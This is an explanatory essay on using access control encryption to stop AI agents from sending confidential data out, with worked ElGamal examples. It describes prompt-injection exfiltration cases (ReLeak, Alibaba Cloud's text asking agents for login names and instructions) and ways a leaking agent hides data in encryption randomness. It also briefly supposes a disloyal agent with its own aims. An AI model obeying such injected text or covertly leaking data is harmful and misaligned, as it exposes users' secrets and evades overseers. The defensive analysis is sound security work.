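# Access Control Encryption as a limit on what an AI agent can send out

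## Why an agent's outgoing data is hard to restrict

Access control encryption (ACE) is cryptography that limits what people can send as well as what they can read. Damgård, Haagh and Orlandi proposed it in *Access Control Encryption* (2016) for organisations that sort people by clearance. Their example is a company with a top-secret military project, where a researcher should be unable to pass secrets to an intern. An AI agent that reads a company's mail and can also write to the outside world is in roughly the researcher's position. Can cryptography stop such an agent from sending data to people who should not have it, even when an attacker has taken over the agent or the agent itself is trying to leak it?

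No published system seems to apply ACE to AI agents, so any conclusion about this use is an inference from the cryptographic papers and from security researchers' measurements of existing agents.

### How data leaves an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, web requests, files and code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes four parts of an agent: the model, a memory, the tools, and the environment in which the tools operate. It divides the tools into retrieval tools, which fetch things (run a search, read a file), and execution tools, which change things (write a file, send an email, run a command). In ordinary software, a programmer fixes most of the steps in advance. An agent's model can choose the steps as it goes, based on the task and whatever it has just read, so nobody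 can list the messages it will send by reading the program beforehand.

Security researchers call it exfiltration when confidential data goes to someone who is not allowed to have it. An agent can exfiltrate data by email, but it can also do so by fetching information, even if it changes nothing, because every fetch sends a request. A search query goes to the search company, and a request for a web page gives the site the page's full address, which can hold a lot of text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how a malicious page can induce the agent to load an address on the attacker's site with a private value added to the end. The attacker then reads the value in the site's logs. The agent may load the address in the background, for instance as an embedded image, so the user sees nothing.

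A list of trusted sites offers limited protection because many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and an attacker can route the request through one of them. OpenAI instead lets the agent fetch a URL automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact URL on the public web. For any other URL, the agent has to try a different site or the user gets a warning. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI presents it as a guarantee about URLs only. Email, file uploads and calls to other companies' software each need a separate rule.

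Reading an agent's answers isn't enough to tell whether it has sent data out. *Silent Egress* (2026) used recorded network traffic instead of the text that agents showed their users, and found that data could leave through tool calls with no sign of it in the answer.

### How an agent comes to leak

The usual explanation of these thefts comes from the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

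- the agent has access to private data;
- text or images that an attacker controls can reach the agent;
- the agent can communicate with the outside in some way that could carry the data.

The attack that connects them is prompt injection, a term Willison coined. Language models follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in a document, because everything reaches the model as one sequence of text. An attacker can email the assistant and ask it to forward the user's password-reset messages. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when, as in this example, the instructions arrive in content that the agent retrieves.

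Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft. But an office assistant needs private data to be useful, and strangers control the text of its incoming mail. That leaves outside communication as the condition one might hope to restrict, and ACE addresses it.

Attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, show how hard it is to restrict what an agent sends out. In December 2026 the research team Cato AI Labs described three such attacks under the name ReLeak. According to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), an attack could start with a single email containing hidden instructions, which the victim never had to open. When the victim later asked Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot searched the mailbox, found the instructions and followed them too. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI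 Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. A documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, the sealed-off environment for running code, failed. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attack that used them.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, which allowed what was then the first known "zero-click" attack on any AI agent. A year later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a way to steal emails and login codes through Copilot with one click. Willison had already observed that vendors usually repair these flaws by closing the particular exit that the attack used. As far as anyone knows, the repairs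 work, but attackers can still look for other exits.

Another case came to light the same week as ReLeak. A developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was answering some ordinary queries with a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text included a request for the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the agent's task and the agent's instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer's checks showed a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, so a rule to trust established suppliers would have allowed the request.

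*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Newer models do better. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, The Decoder gives a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts on a more general test, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Hijacking is therefore now rare for the best models, which may be good enough for many uses. But a low success rate is a weak basis for a guarantee, because an attacker who can email everyone in a large company gets far more than 15 attempts. Attackers have begun to try this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the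 security firm Barracuda found hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails.

Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would not be safe. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked but never checked that the click was real, so any other browser extension could forge one and make the assistant read the user's Gmail and calendar. Data can also leak without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected all the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

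Ideally, a restriction on sending would hold no matter what has gone wrong inside the sender. Researchers in military computing developed such a rule half a century ago.

### No read-up and no write-down

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula published their model in 1973, to put the US Defense Department's rules for classified information into a form that a computer could enforce. Slightly simplified, it gives every user a clearance level and lays down two rules. No read-up: a user may not receive data from a higher level. No write-down: a user may not send data to a lower level. With three levels, the permitted flows are these:

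| Sender's clearance | to public | to secret | to top secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| public | yes | yes | yes |
| secret | no | yes | yes |
| top secret | no | no | yes |

Information can move up the security levels but never down. Both rules are needed to ensure this. No read-up restricts the reader, and it works as long as every secret stays in a document marked secret. But if someone with top-secret clearance copies a paragraph into a document marked public, an intern with only public access can read it without breaking that rule. Only no write-down, which restricts the writer, forbids the copying.

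Damgård and colleagues give two reasons why a loyal person with clearance might do that. The person may make a mistake, or a virus may have infected their machine. In the second case, the person's loyalty doesn't matter, because software they don't control is doing the writing. The rule therefore has to hold whether or not the machine is infected.

The no write-down rule fits AI agents well because it restricts a cleared party in the same way whatever might cause a leak. A hijacked assistant is a cleared party with a compromised machine, and the coding assistant that leaked passwords is a cleared party making a mistake. An agent with aims of its own would be a disloyal insider.

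The no write-down rule is also more restrictive for an agent than it was for a clerk in 1973. An agent that has read a secret file must count as secret from then on, since nobody can be sure what its later messages contain. The Bell–LaPadula model would still let it read public material, but reading a public web page means sending a request to a public server, which is a write-down. Taken strictly, the rule would let an agent read the salary list or search the web, but not search the web after reading the salary list. The original model exempts certain trusted parties from the rule, so they may move data to a lower level. An authorised decision to do this is called declassification, and any workable scheme for agents will probably need a good deal of it.

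In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter standard called noninterference. A system meets it if no change to the secret inputs can alter what uncleared users see. A system can obey Bell–LaPadula and still fail this test, for example by answering public queries more slowly whenever someone is working on secret files. Agents are far from passing it. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that an agent's choice of which web pages to open can reveal its private context to whoever runs those pages, even if no request contains a confidential word.

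### What ordinary encryption can and cannot enforce

Encryption is a natural tool for enforcing no read-up, but it has limits as a way to enforce rules about who learns what. Explaining those limits requires a few terms.

In public-key encryption, each receiver has a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can use the public key to turn a message into a ciphertext, the scrambled form that the sender transmits, but only the holder of the private key can recover the message.

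Encryption is randomized, so the same message gives a different ciphertext every time. Without this randomness, an eavesdropper could encrypt a guess such as "yes" with the public key and check whether the result matched the intercepted ciphertext.

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

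A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A sender can use one to show that a ciphertext is correctly formed without disclosing the message inside.

Cryptographers usually promise that an attack has at most a negligible probability of success, not that it is impossible. A probability is negligible if, as the security parameter κ (roughly, the length of the keys) grows, it eventually falls below 1/p(κ) for every polynomial p. For example, 2<sup>−κ</sup> is negligible, and at κ = 128 it is about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>.

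If each of the three clearance levels has its own key pair and every document is encrypted for its level, the no read-up rule is enforced, because the intern has no private key for secret documents. The no write-down rule is not enforced. An agent with secret clearance can decrypt a secret file, re-encrypt the contents with an accomplice's public key and send them, since anyone can encrypt with a public key, whatever their clearance. More refined schemes, such as attribute-based encryption, let an organisation specify in detail who can decrypt what, but as Damgård and colleagues point out, they too let a malicious sender encrypt anything for anyone. Restricting access to the encryption keys would not help by itself, because the accomplice can supply a new key or the agent can send the file unencrypted.

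Requiring senders to sign their messages doesn't stop exfiltration, because it relies on receivers to discard messages from senders who had no right to send to them. This protects an honest receiver from unwanted messages, but a receiver who is stealing data will read a message with the wrong signature or none. Exfiltration normally involves two dishonest parties, or one dishonest party and one that has been hijacked.

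Even if a guard on the line lets through only correctly formed ciphertexts addressed to permitted receivers, the agent can leak a secret through the random choices it makes when encrypting. It encrypts a harmless message for a permitted colleague repeatedly, with new random choices each time, until the last byte of the ciphertext equals one byte of the secret. If that last byte behaves like a random one, this takes 256 tries on average, which a computer can do quickly. The colleague decrypts the harmless message and notices nothing, while an accomplice who can see the traffic reads the byte without any key. A thousand such messages carry a thousand bytes, enough for many passwords. A zero-knowledge proof of correct form would not detect the leak, because all these ciphertexts are correctly formed.

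Cryptography alone cannot enforce the no write-down rule. As Damgård and colleagues point out, a sender with an unrestricted channel can always broadcast the secret unencrypted, so someone has to control the channel. Current systems use a guard who knows the policy and blocks forbidden messages, so everyone must identify themselves to the guard, who learns who is writing to whom. Access Control Encryption (ACE) replaces the guard with a sanitizer, which re-randomises every ciphertext without needing to know the sender, the receiver or the policy.

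## What access control encryption promises

In an ACE system, every participant acts in a role, such as one of the three clearance levels. A sender holds an encryption key for its role, and a receiver holds a decryption key for its role. The policy is a table P, where P(i,j) = 1 if role i may send to role j and 0 if it may not. If top secret is role 1, secret is role 2 and public is role 3, the Bell–LaPadula rules set P(i,j) = 1 exactly when i ≥ j. The table can hold any pattern of ones and zeros, so the roles need not be ranked.

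### The path of a message

In the model of Damgård and colleagues, a sender encrypts a message and sends the ciphertext to the sanitizer. The sanitizer runs a fixed randomised procedure on it and publishes the result where every receiver can see it, for example on a shared disk. Nobody can address a message to one receiver alone. The intern sees a ciphertext for every message the top-secret researchers send, but cannot read any of them. The sanitizer publishes everything to everyone because, if it chose who should get each ciphertext, it could tell apart senders with different permissions, which the scheme aims to prevent.

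*On Access Control Encryption without Sanitization* (Boschini, Damgård and Orlandi, 2022) lists the assumptions behind this model: senders and receivers have no direct channel between them, a trusted party generates the keys, and each party is either a sender or a receiver but not both. The last assumption fits an AI agent poorly, because an agent routinely sends and receives.

The ban on direct channels matters most, because a hijacked agent with any route around the sanitizer can ignore its keys. In the ReLeak attacks, data left Copilot through such routes, namely image addresses and file links. An organisation would have to close every such route by ordinary means before ACE could add any protection.

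The sanitizer also has to change the ciphertexts, since an agent could otherwise hide data in its random choices. An agent that encrypts a message T times and sends the most suitable result can hide about log<sub>2</sub> T bits. Boschini and colleagues cite a folklore result that practically any encryption scheme leaves a hidden channel of this logarithmic size unless a trusted party sanitizes the ciphertexts. The best guarantee they found without a sanitizer is weaker, in that forbidden parties may manage to communicate, but anyone else can then read what they exchange. This might deter a spy who fears discovery, but it would not protect a company whose agent leaks passwords, because anyone could read them.

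ACE has to work even when the sender and receiver are both dishonest and have agreed on a plan beforehand, so signatures can't replace the sanitizer.

### Why the sanitizer does not simply block messages

Once all traffic passes through one point, the sanitizer could act like the guard in current systems and drop whatever the policy forbids. Damgård and colleagues accept that this works, but object to how much information the guard would need. It would learn who writes to whom, and would need an update, directly or indirectly, whenever a new user joined. The company also could not outsource the job without revealing its internal affairs.

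In access control encryption (ACE), the sanitizer learns only when each message arrived and how long it was. It can't avoid learning these because it has to process every message, but it learns nothing else about the traffic.

In *Access Control Encryption for Equality, Comparison, and More*, Fuchsbauer, Gay and colleagues call such a sanitizer semi-honest, meaning that it follows its instructions but may collude with others to learn more than it should. Messages stay secret even if it colludes with dishonest receivers. But no scheme can enforce the ban on forbidden sending if the sanitizer colludes with the leaker, because it can forward the secret itself. Damgård and colleagues suggest spreading the trust by having several parties jointly compute the sanitizer's output or by passing each ciphertext through a chain of sanitizers.

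Not every organisation that runs AI agents will share the original motive. If a company operates the checkpoint on its own machines and doesn't mind if each message's sender and recipient are visible there, an ordinary guard that drops forbidden messages and delivers the rest only to their addressees would enforce no write-down without any new cryptography. The case for ACE is stronger when an outside firm runs the checkpoint, or when the company doesn't want a full record of its traffic on a machine that an attacker could break into.

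### The five algorithms

Damgård and colleagues define an ACE scheme as five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Who runs it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | key authority | security parameter κ, policy P | master secret key msk, public parameters pp |
| Key generation (Gen) | key authority | msk, a role, the type of key | encryption key ek<sub>i</sub>, decryption key dk<sub>j</sub> or sanitizer key rk |
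| Encrypt (Enc) | sender | ek<sub>i</sub>, message m | ciphertext c |
| Sanitize (San) | sanitizer | rk, c | sanitized ciphertext c′ |
| Decrypt (Dec) | receiver | dk<sub>j</sub>, c′ | a message, or the symbol ⊥ for failure |

The key authority is the trusted party that generates the keys. It supplies the policy once, at setup, and the keys then encode it, so the sanitizer can work without a copy of the policy. In the schemes of Fuchsbauer and colleagues, the sanitizer needs only the public parameters and has no key of its own for an attacker to steal.

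The encryption algorithm takes no receiver as input. An agent that encrypts with the key for the secret level writes to every role that level may write to. It can't send a note to one top-secret manager and keep it from everyone else with secret clearance, unless it also encrypts the note inside the message with ordinary encryption. *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* (2023) instead lets the sender choose a particular receiver, and hides both identities from everyone else, including the sanitizer.

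Damgård and colleagues also define a role 0, which may not send to or receive from anyone. Its "keys" are just the public parameters, so it represents an outsider with no issued keys.

### Correctness and the no-read rule

A scheme is correct if permitted messages arrive intact. For every message m and every pair of roles with P(i,j) = 1,

Pr[ Dec(dk<sub>j</sub>, San(rk, Enc(ek<sub>i</sub>, m))) ≠ m ] ≤ negl(κ),

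where negl(κ) is some negligible function of the security parameter. Fuchsbauer and colleagues add a condition called detectability: if P(i,j) = 0, decryption returns ⊥ except with negligible probability. Receivers need something like this in practice, because they see all the traffic and have to tell the messages meant for them from noise.

Cryptographers define the two security rules as games. A challenger runs the system honestly. The adversary can be any efficient program, and it represents all the dishonest parties working together with pooled keys.

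In the no-read game, the adversary may collect keys of every kind, including the sanitizer's, and may request encryptions of messages of its choice under any role. It then submits two messages of equal length, m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub>, and two sender roles, i<sub>0</sub> and i<sub>1</sub>. The challenger flips a coin b, encrypts m<sub>b</sub> under role i<sub>b</sub> and hands over the ciphertext without sanitizing it. The adversary tries to guess the coin. A correct guess wins in either of two cases:

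- **Payload privacy:** the adversary has no decryption key for any role that i<sub>0</sub> or i<sub>1</sub> may write to.
- **Sender anonymity:** the two messages are identical, and each of the adversary's decryption keys belongs to a role that both senders may write to or that neither may.

The no-read rule holds if no adversary wins noticeably more than half the time. Since the adversary may hold the sanitizer key and sees the unsanitized ciphertext, the rule protects against a sanitizer that conspires with any number of senders and unauthorised receivers. The adversary may also hold the encryption keys for i<sub>0</sub> and i<sub>1</sub>, so being able to write in a role doesn't let someone read what others write in it. A company could let an agent file top-secret reports that the agent can't open afterwards.

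Sender anonymity in this form hides the sender's role even from people entitled to read the message. Fuchsbauer and colleagues hide it only from those who can't decrypt, and remark that none of the applications described in 2016 needs more. Kim and Wu make the same choice in *Access Control Encryption for General Policies from Standard Assumptions*. A company with AI agents probably wouldn't need the stronger version, since it will usually want the recipient to know which agent wrote a message.

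The no-read rule protects messages that an honest sender has encrypted properly. It does not stop a sender who wants to leak a message, so ACE also needs the no-write rule.

### The no-write game

The no-write game of Damgård and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The challenger runs setup and gives the adversary the public parameters.
2. The adversary collects encryption and decryption keys for roles of its choice. It can also name a role and a message and get back the sanitized encryption, which models the published traffic that everyone can see.
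3. The adversary submits a ciphertext c and names a role i′. The ciphertext can be anything at all, including plain text or a string of bits that carries a hidden signal.
4. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, it sanitizes c. On tails, it picks a random message, encrypts it under role i′ and sanitizes that instead.
5. The adversary receives the result. It may collect more keys and more sanitized encryptions, and then it guesses how the coin fell.

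The adversary wins if it guesses correctly and meets three conditions:

- It never asked for the sanitizer key.
- It had the encryption key for i′ before step 3, or i′ is role 0.
- P(i,j) = 0 for every role i whose encryption key it had before step 3 and every role j whose decryption key it obtained at any time.

The first condition excludes a corrupt sanitizer, against which no scheme could help. The second is needed because, if i′ were a role that may write to the adversary's receivers, the random message would decrypt properly on tails and the adversary could recognise it. Role 0 is for an adversary that holds no encryption keys but must still name a role. Without the third condition, an adversary with keys for a permitted sender and receiver could win trivially by decrypting the result and looking for its own message.

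Nothing leaks if the adversary can't do noticeably better than chance at this guessing game, because a leak would improve its guesses. Suppose a leaker and an accomplice had a trick for getting one secret bit past the sanitizer, and the accomplice read the bit correctly with probability ½ + ε. The adversary could then choose a random bit, prepare c with the trick, apply the accomplice's decoding to whatever comes back, and guess heads if the decoded bit matches the chosen one and tails otherwise. On heads, this guess is right with probability ½ + ε. On tails, what comes back doesn't depend on the chosen bit, so the guess is right half the time. Overall, the adversary wins with probability ½ + ε/2. The no-write rule allows only a negligible excess over ½, so ε must be negligible.

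Sending many messages doesn't help the leaker much. Kim and Wu note that a standard argument extends security from one challenge ciphertext to several, and a thousand times a negligible quantity is still negligible. An agent might try to leak a secret by re-encrypting a harmless message until the ciphertext's last byte matches a byte of the secret. The sanitizer prevents this by turning the chosen ciphertext into one that, to an accomplice without a suitable decryption key, looks the same as an encryption of a random message.

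The third condition treats encryption and decryption keys differently. Encryption keys that the adversary obtains after step 3 don't count against it, so if an agent gets a new encryption key on Friday, the ciphertexts it sent on Monday remain useless to its accomplice. Decryption keys count whenever the adversary obtains them, because the accomplice may have stored everything the sanitizer published and could use a key stolen on Friday to open Monday's messages.

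Fuchsbauer and colleagues found a slip in how the 2016 paper measures the adversary's advantage in both games, which it defines as 2·|Pr[win] − ½|. An adversary that breaks the rules on purpose, for instance by submitting two messages of different lengths in the no-read game, never wins. Its advantage is then 2·|0 − ½| = 1, the largest possible value, so no scheme could meet the definition. Fuchsbauer and colleagues drop the absolute value so that only winning more than half the time counts.

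They also changed the no-write game to require that the sanitizer not reject the adversary's ciphertext, so the guarantee does not cover rejection as a possible signal. The 2016 schemes avoid rejections by publishing a random encryption in place of a malformed ciphertext. Another gap is that the adversary sees other people's ciphertexts only after sanitization. Later authors strengthened the definition to cover unsanitized ones.

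### One permitted pair removes the guarantee

Under the no-write rule, dishonest senders and receivers can't pass anything through the sanitizer, even if any number of them pool their keys and plan together, as long as the policy allows no sender in the group to write to any receiver in it. If the policy permits even one such pair, the guarantee no longer applies to the whole group.

Suppose an agent has the encryption key for secret and an intern has the decryption key for public. The policy forbids secret to write to public, so the two can't exchange anything. But if the intern gives the agent the intern's own encryption key, the coalition contains a permitted pair, because public may write to public. The agent can then encrypt the salary list with the new key, and the intern can read it. A colleague with secret clearance could also help, because the agent may write to the colleague, who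 can decrypt the list and carry it out of the building.

Pooling the keys is also a problem for an agent that reads secret mail and writes secret replies. If it holds both keys for its role, it forms a permitted pair by itself, because secret may write to secret, so the 2016 guarantee doesn't cover it even if its only accomplice is the intern. The assumption that no party both sends and receives avoids this case only by excluding such agents.

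*Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* gives a definition that fits better. It separates the leaker from the listener, gives each a set of keys, and forbids any transfer from leaker to listener if no party on the leaker's side may write to any party on the listener's side. Under this definition, the agent's own decryption key does no harm as long as the intern doesn't get it. With the 2016 schemes, it would probably be simpler to keep the decryption key in separate software that passes the agent only the decrypted text.

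### The rule follows the sender's role

Kim and Wu point out that standard ACE policies depend only on the identities of the sender and the receiver. The no-write rule therefore applies regardless of a message's content. If an agent with secret clearance writes to a public recipient to ask about opening hours, the recipient gets noise, just as if the agent had sent the salary list.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose an agent has the encryption key for the public role, and the salary list reaches it through a misfiled document or a careless user. The agent is allowed to write to everyone, so if it sends the list, ACE will deliver it to everyone, and correctness guarantees that it arrives intact. The coding assistant that collected live passwords during a routine review would have been in this position if its owner had given it a public role.

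ACE therefore leaves part of the problem to whoever assigns the roles. An agent's role must be at least as high as the level of the most confidential thing it can read. If the agent reads something more confidential halfway through a task, someone has to take away its old encryption key before it sends anything else, and none of ACE's five algorithms does that. Even with the right role, an agent can send anything it knows to anyone its role may write to, whether or not they need it for their work. Kim and Wu propose an extension in which the policy can also restrict what a message contains.

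## The basic scheme, step by step

The simplest ACE scheme in the 2016 paper has one role that may send, one receiver who may read, and outsiders who may do neither. Damgård and colleagues built it from ElGamal encryption, a public-key system from 1985. They then ran several copies side by side to enforce policies with many roles.

### ElGamal encryption

ElGamal works in a group, which for this purpose is a finite set of elements that can be multiplied and divided without ever leaving the set. A small example is the set of eleven numbers {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16, 18} with multiplication modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For instance, 13 × 13 = 169, and 169 leaves a remainder of 8, so 13 × 13 = 8 in this group. Each of the eleven numbers is a power of g = 2:

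| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The next power, 2<sup>11</sup>, is 1 again, so exponents work modulo 11. The number of elements in a group is its order, written q. Here q = 11, which is prime. In a group of prime order, the powers of any element except 1 include every element of the group, and the sanitizer will depend on this.

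The receiver picks a secret exponent x and publishes h = g<sup>x</sup>. To encrypt a message m, which must be a group element, the sender picks a random exponent r and sends the pair (g<sup>r</sup>, m·h<sup>r</sup>). The receiver raises the first element to the power x, which gives g<sup>rx</sup> = h<sup>r</sup>, and divides the second element by h<sup>r</sup> to recover m.

An eavesdropper knows g and h, and could read everything by working out x, the exponent that turns g into h. This exponent is called a discrete logarithm. With eleven elements, anyone can look it up in the table. In a well-chosen group with about 2<sup>256</sup> elements, no published method for ordinary computers can find it in a reasonable time.

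ElGamal needs a somewhat stronger assumption, called decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH). *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, states roughly that, given g, g<sup>a</sup> and g<sup>b</sup> for random secret exponents a and b, no efficient algorithm can tell g<sup>ab</sup> from a random group element. If a = x and b = r, then h<sup>r</sup> is g<sup>ab</sup>, so it looks random to anyone who knows neither exponent. That makes m·h<sup>r</sup> look random too, whatever m is, and the whole ciphertext looks like two random group elements. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this step for an adversary who sees a single ciphertext.

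DDH can fail even where discrete logarithms are hard. If the example used all 22 nonzero remainders modulo 23, with a g whose powers cover all of them, an observer could test whether each number is a square, which reveals whether its exponent is even. The parities of a and b determine the parity of ab, so the observer could often tell a random element from g<sup>ab</sup>. The test stays easy however large the modulus is. The eleven numbers in the table are exactly the squares, so the test can't distinguish between them.

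ElGamal encryption is also homomorphic, which means that anyone can calculate with encrypted messages without decrypting them. Multiplying two ciphertexts element by element gives an encryption of the product of their messages. Raising both elements of an encryption of m to the power s gives an encryption of m<sup>s</sup>. An encryption of 1 therefore remains an encryption of 1 when raised to any power.

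### One sender and one receiver

The key authority picks two independent random exponents, x and α. The receiver gets x as its decryption key. The sender gets α as its encryption key, and the sanitizer also gets α. The group, its generator g, and h = g<sup>x</sup> are public. A message then goes through three steps.

1. **Encrypt.** The sender picks random exponents r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> and sends four elements:
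 (c<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>, c<sub>3</sub>) = (g<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup>, g<sup>α</sup>h<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup>, g<sup>r<sub>2</sub></sup>, m·h<sup>r<sub>2</sub></sup>).
2. **Sanitize.** The sanitizer picks random exponents s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> and publishes two elements:
 (c<sub>0</sub>′, c<sub>1</sub>′) = (c<sub>2</sub>·c<sub>0</sub><sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup>·g<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup>, c<sub>3</sub>·(g<sup>−α</sup>c<sub>1</sub>)<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup>·h<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup>).
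3. **Decrypt.** The receiver computes c<sub>1</sub>′ / (c<sub>0</sub>′)<sup>x</sup>.

The elements c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are an ElGamal encryption of g<sup>α</sup>, which serves as a pass. The elements c<sub>2</sub> and c<sub>3</sub> are an ordinary ElGamal encryption of the message. The sanitizer divides the content of the pass by g<sup>α</sup>, raises the result to a random power, and multiplies it into the encrypted message. If the pass was genuine, the division leaves an encryption of 1, so the multiplication doesn't change the message.

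To see what happens with a false pass, suppose the sender used some exponent a in place of α. Collecting the powers of g and h gives

c<sub>0</sub>′ = g<sup>R</sup> and c<sub>1</sub>′ = m·g<sup>(a−α)s<sub>1</sub></sup>·h<sup>R</sup>, where R = r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>.

Decryption removes h<sup>R</sup> and leaves m·g<sup>(a−α)s<sub>1</sub></sup>. A sender who knows α uses a = α, so the extra factor is g<sup>0</sup> = 1 and the receiver gets m. For anyone else, g<sup>a−α</sup> is not 1, and its powers cover the whole group. The sanitizer chose the exponent s<sub>1</sub> at random, so the extra factor is a uniformly random element, and so is the product. Holding x doesn't help the receiver, because decrypting with x yields only this product.

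The sanitizer needs s<sub>2</sub> to stop a sender who knows α from signalling through its random choices. If the sender sets r<sub>1</sub> = 0, then c<sub>0</sub> = 1 and g<sup>−α</sup>c<sub>1</sub> = 1, so raising them to the power s<sub>1</sub> changes nothing. Without s<sub>2</sub>, the sanitizer would then publish c<sub>2</sub> and c<sub>3</sub> exactly as the sender chose them, and an accomplice with no decryption key could read a signal from their last digits. Including s<sub>2</sub> makes the exponent R random whatever the sender does.

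It also matters that knowing x doesn't help in finding α. *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* shows what can go wrong in a simpler design, where every step combines bit strings with exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that undoes itself when repeated. The sender XORs the message with its key K<sub>1</sub>, the sanitizer XORs the result with K<sub>1</sub> ⊕ K<sub>2</sub>, and the receiver recovers the message by XORing with its own key K<sub>2</sub>. But the receiver can also encrypt a message with K<sub>2</sub>. The sanitizer then replaces K<sub>2</sub> with K<sub>1</sub>, and the original sender can read the result, so a permission meant to be one-way works in both directions. The ElGamal scheme avoids this because the receiver can't use x to write and the sender can't use α to read.

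### The same steps in numbers

Let x = 3, so h = 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, and let α = 5, so g<sup>α</sup> = 9. The message is m = 13. The sender picks r<sub>1</sub> = 4 and r<sub>2</sub> = 6 and computes, modulo 23:

- c<sub>0</sub> = 2<sup>4</sup> = 16
- c<sub>1</sub> = 9 × 8<sup>4</sup> = 9 × 2 = 18
- c<sub>2</sub> = 2<sup>6</sup> = 18
- c<sub>3</sub> = 13 × 8<sup>6</sup> = 13 × 13 = 8

The unsanitized ciphertext is (16, 18, 18, 8). The sanitizer picks s<sub>1</sub> = 2 and s<sub>2</sub> = 7. Dividing by 9 is the same as multiplying by 18, since 9 × 18 = 162 leaves a remainder of 1. So g<sup>−α</sup>c<sub>1</sub> = 18 × 18 = 2, and the sanitizer gets:

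- c<sub>0</sub>′ = 18 × 16<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>7</sup> = 18 × 3 × 13 = 12
- c<sub>1</sub>′ = 8 × 2<sup>2</sup> × 8<sup>7</sup> = 8 × 4 × 12 = 16

The receiver sees (12, 16), computes 12<sup>3</sup> = 3 modulo 23, and divides 16 by 3. Dividing by 3 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 8, and 16 × 8 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, the original message.

Suppose the sender doesn't know α and guesses 6. It uses 2<sup>6</sup> = 18 in place of 9, so c<sub>1</sub> becomes 18 × 2 = 13 and the other three elements stay the same. The sanitizer, with the same random choices, computes g<sup>−α</sup>c<sub>1</sub> = 18 × 13 = 4 and publishes (12, 18). The receiver decrypts this to 18 × 8 = 6. The guess was one too high, which multiplied the message by 2<sup>1×2</sup> = 4 and changed it from 13 to 13 × 4 = 6 modulo 23.

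An accomplice who holds x and knows about the wrong guess still can't work back from 6 to 13, because only the sanitizer knows s<sub>1</sub>. For the eleven possible values of s<sub>1</sub>, the receiver gets:

| s<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypted value | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 |

Every group element appears exactly once. Any other message would give the same eleven values in a different order, so each value is equally likely whatever the sender wrote. Even when s<sub>1</sub> is 0 and 13 comes through unchanged, the accomplice cannot tell whether the sender wrote 13 or the sanitizer turned a different message into 13.

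In this tiny group, a leaker could try all eleven values of α, sending an agreed message several times under each. The accomplice would watch for the value under which the message always arrives intact. In a group with 2<sup>256</sup> elements, there are about 10<sup>77</sup> values to try. At a billion guesses a second, the leaker would cover about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of them in a billion years.

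A leaker who obtains α without guessing it can write as freely as any permitted sender. Even g<sup>α</sup> is enough, because the encryption formula doesn't use α in any other form. A leaker could also copy c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> from somebody else's unsanitized ciphertext and reuse them to send any new message. The receiver normally sees neither of those elements, because the sanitizer publishes only the combined result.

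### Three clearance levels

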